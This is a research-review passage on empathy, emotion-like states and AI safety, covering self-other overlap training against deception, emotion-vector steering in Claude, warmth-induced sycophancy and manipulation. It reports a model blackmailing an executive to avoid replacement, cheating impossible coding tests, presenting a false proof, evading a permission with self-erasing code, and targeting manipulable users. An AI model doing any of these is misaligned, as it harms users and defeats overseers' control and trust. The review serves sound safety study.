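Some researchers, inspired by brain-imaging studies of empathy, look for similar activity inside neural networks. Wyrick's master's dissertation at the University of Bath used a simple game in which two characters, Frog and Toad, lose energy on rough ground and can become stuck. A player can use one unit of energy to give the other player two units. Wyrick trained very small networks, with 5 to 50 neurons in each layer, on about six million game states, and looked for neurons that became more active both when Frog was in distress and when Toad was.

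Such neurons appeared under some of the 50 training set-ups. In the examples Wyrick lists, the networks where the pattern was strong also made fewer errors. But the game world moves forward only if both players do, so Frog has to rescue Toad to keep scoring. The networks also learned from labels that gave the approximately best move in each state, including when to help. A network that has to react to distress in either character can save space by using one neuron for both. A purely selfish player would need the same representation in this game.

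Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, tried to create the overlap deliberately, in language models. They wrote pairs of nearly identical prompts. In one of each pair, the model itself intends to steal an object and has to recommend a room to itself. In the other, a burglar called Bob intends to steal it and the model has to recommend a room to Bob. The researchers compared the numbers that the two prompts produced at one layer of the network, and adjusted the model to make them more alike:

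loss = average of (activation for self − activation for Bob)²

This training did not reward the models for honest answers. Carauleanu and colleagues then tested them on a story in which the model and Bob are both trying to get an expensive object. Only the model knows which room the object is in, and Bob asks it where to look. The researchers counted it as deception if the model recommended a room with a cheap object. They trained each model five times and tested each version on 250 variations of the story.

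| Model | Parameters | Deceptive before training | Deceptive when told to be honest | Deceptive after overlap training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 7 billion | 73.6% | 73.2% | 17.3% |
| Gemma 2 | 27 billion | 100% | 100% | 9.4% |
| CalmeRys | 78 billion | 100% | 100% | 2.7% |

The training had a large effect and barely reduced general ability. On a broad test of conversation, the two larger models' scores fell by about half a point out of ten, and Mistral's did not fall. In a different story, about a treasure hunt, the training also cut the two larger models' rate of deception from about 100 per cent to zero, but Mistral's stayed at almost 100 per cent. In a third story, about escaping from a room, Mistral's rate fell from 99 to 59 per cent.

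The results may have a simpler explanation than empathy. A model that recommends a room to itself will name the one with the valuable object. If training makes it process Bob's request the same way, it will name that room for Bob too, which happens to be the honest answer. The treasure hunt suggests that the larger models learned something broader, but that story also involves telling a rival where a valuable object is. The evidence about what changed inside the models is also mixed. In Gemma, the researchers' first measure of overlap across the network did not change, and they found an increase only when they looked at a different set of layers.

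A small simulation gives somewhat better evidence that the method can reduce deception even when deception is rewarded. One agent knows which of two landmarks is the goal, and a second agent that can't tell them apart follows it. The first agent earns a reward for leading the second into a trap. After overlap training, it behaved much more like an honest agent, even though trapping was still rewarded. The researchers also used overlap to detect deception, by measuring how differently an agent's network responded when the other agent was nearby. With a few hundred runs or more, they could nearly always tell a deceptive agent from an honest one.

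However, honesty is only one part of avoiding harm. After training, the models truthfully tell Bob, a burglar, where the valuables are, and the clinic's letter is also entirely honest.

Reducing the difference between self and others could make foresight worse. GPT-4o misjudged Emily's neighbour because it attributed to him knowledge that only the reader had, and a model that separates its own view less sharply from other people's might make that mistake more often. Carauleanu and colleagues tested for this with a story in which the model had to say where Bob believed an object was. Two models still answered correctly every time, while the largest model's accuracy fell from 100 to 95 per cent. That is a small loss on an easy question, and Carauleanu and colleagues expect larger experiments to need an explicit safeguard against such losses.

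They have not yet tried the method on models that conceal their aims over long periods. They also suggest a more ambitious version, which would increase the overlap between a model's representations of its own preferences and its user's. This is closer to what Hinton asks for. But the clinic agent's user is the manager, who wants the bill paid, so the training would also have to cover the parents.

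## Can emotion-like states and empathy make an AI less safe?

Research on Claude in 2026 suggests that a language model can acquire emotion-like states from its training text without anyone designing them, and that some of these states make it behave worse. People who want to build care or empathy into AI mostly assume that today's systems have nothing like these states. Separately, researchers have trained models to sound more empathetic and found that the models told people more falsehoods.

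### Finding emotion concepts inside Claude

When a language model reads a text, each of its layers represents every word, or part of a word, as a long list of numbers called *activations*. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic looked for patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations that correspond to particular emotions.

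They started with 171 words for emotions, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate". For each word, they had Claude write twelve one-paragraph stories on each of 100 topics, with a character who feels that emotion. They fed the stories back into Claude, recorded its activations, and averaged them over each story, leaving out the opening because the emotion might not be clear yet. They then averaged over all the stories for each emotion and subtracted what the emotions had in common:

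emotion vector = average activations for that emotion − average activations for all the emotions

The researchers also removed patterns that were prominent in emotionally neutral text. The result is a direction in the model's activations. The concept is more active when the activations lie further in that direction.

One check used a message from someone who feels great after taking Tylenol and wants more. The researchers changed only the dose, from 1,000 milligrams to a life-threatening 8,000. The "terrified" vector was more active at the higher dose. The writer was just as cheerful, so the vector seems to have responded to the danger, not the mood. De Sousa thought fear helps people pick out what matters, and a state that responds to a single changed digit could help a machine do the same. But the check does not show that the model needs this state to notice the danger.

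To test whether the vectors affect what Claude does, the researchers *steered* it, which means adding a vector to the activations while the model runs:

steered activations = activations + strength × emotion vector

In one experiment, Claude chose between pairs of 64 activities, and the researchers converted its choices into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2,465, and helping to defraud elderly people of their savings scored 583. Steering with "blissful" while Claude read about an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual chess scale, an activity that had been chosen half the time would be chosen about 77 per cent of the time after the first change and about 15 per cent after the second.

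Sofroniew and colleagues call these states *functional emotions*. They stress that the states may work quite differently from human emotions and that having them does not imply that the model feels anything.

### Desperation and calm

The researchers also steered the model in the staged blackmail test at the invented firm. They used an early version of Sonnet 4.5 that blackmailed the executive in 22 per cent of runs. The released version rarely does so, according to Anthropic's summary of the research, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026). Steering with "desperate" increased blackmail, and steering with "calm" reduced it. Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, report that the rate reached 72 per cent with more desperation and less calm, and fell to zero with the opposite changes.

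Other emotions had less predictable effects. Moderate steering toward anger increased blackmail, but under strong steering the model told the whole company about the affair, so it could no longer use the secret as a threat against the executive. Reducing "nervous" also increased blackmail, perhaps because the model hesitated less, so nervousness seems to have made the model safer in this case.

The "desperate" vector first became active when the model read the executive's emails begging a colleague to keep quiet, and again when it considered its own replacement. The model therefore used the same representation for his desperation and its own, yet it still blackmailed him. Carauleanu and colleagues train a broader overlap between self and other, but the blackmail shows that using the same representation for another's distress and one's own does not guarantee concern for the other person.

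Anthropic found similar effects in coding tasks whose tests no legitimate solution could pass. In one, the model had to add up a list of numbers impossibly fast. The "desperate" vector became more active with each failed attempt, peaked when the model considered a shortcut that would pass the tests without solving the general problem, and subsided once the shortcut had passed. Steering with "desperate" increased this kind of cheating, and steering with "calm" reduced it.

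Reducing "calm" and increasing "desperate" made the model cheat more often by the same amount. When the researchers reduced "calm", the model cheated with outbursts in capital letters. Its written reasoning was sometimes composed and methodical when they increased "desperate", and a reader would then have had no sign that the steering had changed what the model did.

Making a model calm and kind could also make it less safe in some ways. Sofroniew and colleagues found that using the vectors to steer the model towards positive states such as "loving" made it more sycophantic, while steering it away from them made it harsher. A very calm and loving model might not blackmail anyone, but it might agree with a man who has chest pains that he probably doesn't need to worry.

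The vectors come largely from the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict human writing. An angry customer writes a different letter from a satisfied one, so representing emotions helps with prediction. Later training changes how active each vector is. In Sonnet 4.5, it made states such as "gloomy" and "reflective" more active, and intense ones such as "enthusiastic" and "exasperated" less active. So developers already influence these states, whether or not they mean to.

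These results are hard to reconcile with the view that machines are dangerous because they lack affect. If the vectors count as functional affect, the model that blackmailed the executive had it, and increasing one kind made the model more dangerous. Christov-Moore and colleagues propose vulnerable agents whose affect would worsen whenever their own prospects did, as happens to the prospects of a model facing replacement. An agent's safety seems to depend more on which affective states it has, and what they lead it to do, than on whether it has any.

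### Are these states really emotions?

Goldenberg and Gross, two psychologists who study emotion, think the claim that Claude has functional emotions goes too far. In their view, an emotion involves interpreting a situation and then reorganising how the whole system works. A frightened person's attention narrows, her decisions speed up, and these changes last until the danger passes. Claude's emotion vectors change what it writes, but each pass through the network has the same fixed structure, and Goldenberg and Gross see no evidence of such a reorganisation. They are also suspicious of how consistent the vectors are, because brain-imaging studies have not found a reliable pattern for each human emotion. They think the researchers may have found the model's *concepts* of emotions rather than emotions.

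They would accept that a language model had emotions if its emotion-like states produced lasting changes across several parts of its processing. They do not object that Claude lacks a body or conscious feeling. Sofroniew and colleagues grant that the vectors mostly track whichever emotion is relevant at that point in the text, though the model can look back at earlier points to keep track of someone's state. The vectors steer behaviour somewhat as emotions would, so they count as functional affect in the broad sense used here, but they fall well short of what happens in a frightened animal.

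In *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, the cosmologist Peiris (2026) raises an objection that is more serious for safety. She suggests that the model may represent *situations*, such as having few options and little time left. People describe such situations in emotional language, so a "desperate" vector built from stories would overlap with the model's representation of that situation. On this view, steering with "desperate" makes the model act as an agent in that situation would, and emotion plays no part.

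Peiris draws on Anthropic's safety report for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. In one set of tests, steering with positive emotions made destructive actions *more* common, and steering with negative ones made them less common. Anthropic attributed this to negative emotions pushing the model to stop and think. Steering with the personality trait "perfectionist" also made destructive actions less common. Peiris thinks this fits her view better than Anthropic's, since paranoia and perfectionism could both put the model into a situation that calls for caution.

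In another test, the model tried to complete an impossible proof. The "desperate" vector rose as it tried, then dropped when it settled on a trivial workaround. The "hopeful" and "satisfied" vectors then rose as it presented an incorrect proof. Peiris takes this to mean that the vectors tracked whether the model was stuck or finished. But people who wrongly believe they have solved a problem are also satisfied, so this test does not distinguish the two views as clearly as she suggests.

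The link between emotions and preferences also looks weaker in the later report. Across the models it covers, preferred tasks were associated with more intense emotions (correlations of 0.35 to 0.43) but not reliably with more pleasant ones (−0.14 to 0.22). The Sonnet 4.5 result, where "blissful" made an activity more attractive, may not hold for every model.

A LessWrong post, *when emotion descriptors fail ai native functions of emotion*, describes separate research on other models, in which Wang and colleagues studied the "emotion circuits" that produce emotional expression in a model's output. This research supports the idea that emotion representations exist, but it did not repeat the blackmail experiment.

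If Peiris is right, calming a model may change its tone but still leave it acting like a cornered agent. Developers might do better to change the situation, for instance by giving a coding agent an acceptable way to report that a task is impossible. That would make sense on either view, since a model with a way out has less reason to be desperate.

### Warm models and false reassurance

Companies also try to make chatbots *sound* caring. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026; first released in 2025) tested how this affects accuracy. It defines warmth as how far a model's replies lead people to infer good intentions, so it examines the expression of empathy and leaves open whether a model has any.

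The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite the replies in 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations to be warmer without changing the content. They then trained five models, ranging from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies. They tested the original and warm versions of each model on questions about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine, and also added remarks to the questions, such as the user saying they felt down or stating a false belief.

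| What the researchers added to the question | Extra errors by warm models, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The original models' error rates ranged from 4 to 35 per cent across tasks, so an extra 7.4 points is a substantial rise. In one example, a user who feels down says he thinks the Earth is flat. The original model corrects him, while the warm one sympathises and agrees. The Oxford Internet Institute's page about the study, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), gives a more dangerous example. Most models will say that coughing does not prevent a heart attack, but a warm one may call it "an interesting response".

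The warm models did about as well as before on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest lost 8.6 points on general knowledge, so they had not simply become less capable. Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the larger models on the same conversations in a *cold* style, which was direct and emotionally neutral. The cold models made about as many errors as the originals, or fewer. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that models learn to trade accuracy for warmth from people, who often soften the truth to spare someone's feelings, and from human raters who reward warmth over correctness.

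Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, dispute that warmth is to blame. They point out that the earlier study never trained a model on the conversations with the replies left as they were. They did this with a larger set of 15,870 conversations from the same source. These are some of their results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama, as percentages correct or honest:

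| Test | Before training | After training on original replies | After training on warm replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 39 | 25 | 41 |
| Common misconceptions | 74 | 65 | 65 |
| Honesty under pressure | 50 | 34 | 42 |
| Trivia | 66 | 64 | 60 |

Training on the original replies hurt performance at least as much as training on the warm ones on every test here except trivia. Shi and colleagues conclude that the main problem was training on casual conversations that looked nothing like the test questions. Most of the drops in performance shrank when they used training examples closer to the tests.

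The two studies may be compatible. Shi and colleagues trained only small models, which they list as a limitation, while Ibrahim and colleagues ran their cold comparison only on larger ones. Perhaps almost any careless training harms a small model, while warmth itself causes harm in a large one. Training a large model on the unaltered replies would settle this, but nobody seems to have done it.

Shi and colleagues also tried matching the tone to the task. Their training data used a direct tone for mathematics, a firm one for users seeking agreement, and a warm one for those seeking emotional support. This raised the share of questions on which Llama did not give in to the user from 3.7 to 9.6 per cent. Matching the tone clearly reduced sycophancy, but Llama still gave in on more than 90 per cent of the questions.

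When Shi and colleagues added sad, angry, happy or desperate remarks to questions, the models became more honest under pressure, especially with desperate users. But the untrained Llama's accuracy on medical reasoning fell from 43 to 29 per cent, partly because it sometimes directed people to crisis support instead of answering them, although a desperate person who asks about a drug dose may need both.

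Researchers also disagree about whether warmth weakens a model's refusals. Ibrahim and colleagues found that warm models refused harmful requests about as often as before. Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, found that warmth training made models easier to trick into harmful answers. They addressed this by rewriting the training conversations so that users are disagreeable and the assistant stays warm and calms things down without giving in.

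### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI had a similar problem with a model that millions of people were using. On 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o that proved sycophantic, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*. OpenAI had meant to make the model's personality feel more intuitive and effective. It withdrew the update within days and, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, called it "overly flattering or agreeable". Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI's explanation that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and not allowed for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

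The problem extends beyond one update, since any rating of a single reply can miss harm that builds up over weeks. Cheng and colleagues found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did, according to the review *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026). Users preferred the models that did this.

### Bloom's case against empathy

Paul Bloom's *Against Empathy* (2016) argues that feeling what others feel is a poor guide to doing right by them. He compares empathy to a spotlight because it focuses on some people and leaves out everyone else. People empathise more readily with those who are close, attractive or similar to themselves. Empathy also doesn't scale with the number of people harmed, since nobody feels a thousand times worse about a thousand deaths than about one. Bloom doesn't deny that empathy can prompt kindness, but he argues that it often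 misdirects that kindness.

In a 1995 study by Daniel Batson and colleagues, participants heard an interview with Sheri Summers, a ten-year-old with a fatal illness who was waiting for a treatment that would make her life more comfortable. They could move her to the front of the list, ahead of children who needed it more or had waited longer. Of the participants told to imagine how she felt, 73 per cent moved her up, compared with 33 per cent of those told to listen objectively. The participants did not know that Sheri was fictional.

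A warm chatbot may make a similar mistake if it gives a false answer to comfort a sad user and overlooks the harm that answer could do to people outside the conversation, or to the same user a week later. An agent running the clinic's waiting list might likewise see a child sooner because the mother wrote a moving email, while a child whose mother wrote nothing waits longer.

Bloom recommends compassion instead of empathy, guided by reasoning about benefits and drawbacks. Some evidence suggests that the two differ in people. Olga Klimecki, Tania Singer and colleagues trained volunteers to share the distress of people in films, and the volunteers felt worse. When the same volunteers then practised compassion, their positive feelings increased. A helper who isn't overwhelmed can probably help for longer. If desperation affects other models as it affected Claude, an AI that shared a user's desperation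 might also act less carefully than one that stayed calm and wanted to help.

Bloom's objection applies to compassion more than this suggests. Batson used "empathy" to mean feeling sympathetic, compassionate and tender towards someone, which is closer to what this report calls compassion. The participants who moved Sheri up were concerned for her, but not concerned enough for the children she displaced. Giving those children's interests the same weight as hers protects them.

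Engineers can at least write that rule down. Suppose, for illustration, that moving Sheri up the queue does her 30 units of good and does each of three other children 15 units of harm. With equal weights, the total is 30 − 45 = −15, so she waits her turn. If hearing her interview leads someone to double the weight on her interests, the total is 60 − 45 = 15, and she moves ahead of them. A program can keep the weights equal more reliably than a person who has just heard a dying child's interview.

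Weighting every child equally does not help if the program never considers the other children. Bloom's critics can fairly say that many people first came to care about a distant group by imagining one member of it. A program could instead be alerted to the other children by the waiting list, as long as someone makes it check the list before it acts.

### Reading feelings in order to exploit them

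Skill at predicting people's feelings can be used to exploit them as well as to help them. In the 2025 preprint of the warmth study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim and colleagues warned that bad actors could use empathetic AI to exploit vulnerable people. Warmth adds to the danger because it leads people to infer good intentions whether or not the system has any.

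A system may learn to manipulate even when nobody intends it to. Marcus Williams and colleagues trained language models to win approval from simulated users. Even when only 2 per cent of the users were easy to manipulate, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving properly with everyone else. A developer who checked an ordinary sample of conversations could easily have missed the manipulation. Because the users were simulated, the result shows that training can produce this behaviour, but not how often it occurs in deployed chatbots.

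It makes more sense to control how a model uses its ability to read feelings than to keep it bad at reading them. Models pick up this ability from ordinary text, so preventing it would be hard, and a model that can't tell when someone is desperate will hurt people by accident. Developers can avoid rewarding a model for immediate approval, test it on vulnerable users in particular, and forbid it to exploit what it infers about someone's emotional state. They could also give it concern for users' long-term welfare, but it might then deceive users for their own good, so it would need a commitment to honesty as well.

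Anthropic suggests watching a model's emotion vectors for spikes of desperation or panic, as an early warning of misbehaviour. This might catch the model that blackmails an executive, but it could miss one that manipulates calmly. In the Mythos Preview report, Anthropic describes the model getting round a permission with code that then erased itself. The tools used to analyse that episode found signs of concealment and strategic manipulation, but the report gives no readings from the emotion vectors. Peiris proposes taking those readings. If the vectors were flat while the model hid what it had done, a monitor that relied on them would miss some of the behaviour that matters most.

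Anthropic also warns against training models to suppress emotional expression, because they might learn to hide the underlying states instead of losing them.

### What if the machine could suffer?

An AI that feels emotions might itself be harmed. In 2021, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger argued for a ban until 2050 on research that aims to create conscious experience in machines or knowingly risks doing so. He worries that engineers could create suffering without recognising it and then copy it across a huge number of machines. If Claude's "desperate" state came with any feeling, the researchers who amplified it would have caused distress each time. Sofroniew and colleagues' results neither show nor rule out that it does.

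This counts against Stewart's view. If only a being that can feel pain is trustworthy, then making a trustworthy machine means making one that can be hurt. Functional affect seems to avoid this problem, but there is no agreed test for whether a functional state is also felt.

We can't tell whether a system is suffering just by looking at the numbers in its reward. Suppose its task never ends and it discounts future rewards by a factor of γ = 0.9 per step. Adding 10 to every reward adds 10 / (1 − 0.9) = 100 to the value of every situation, so the system ranks its options exactly as before. By adding a large enough constant, an engineer could turn every penalty into a bonus without changing what the system does. Either the sign of a reward has nothing to do with suffering, or engineers could remove the suffering just by adding a constant, and no one knows which.

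The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel describes two risks people face when they can't tell whether a machine matters morally. They may sacrifice human interests by giving full rights to a machine that feels nothing, or commit a grave wrong by denying rights to one that does feel. He and Mara Garza therefore recommend that developers avoid building systems whose moral status is unclear. If engineers deliberately made an agent vulnerable so that it would understand harm to others, it might be such a system.

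Uncertainty about whether an AI has feelings also affects human safety. Switching an AI off is one of the few remedies that still work when others have failed, and people might hesitate to do it if the AI seemed to be begging for its life. An AI that had learned about feelings from human writing could beg convincingly whether or not it had any. Designers who want an AI to have concern for others without this problem could follow Albarracin and colleagues, whose agents weigh a partner's results directly and don't need to feel pain themselves.
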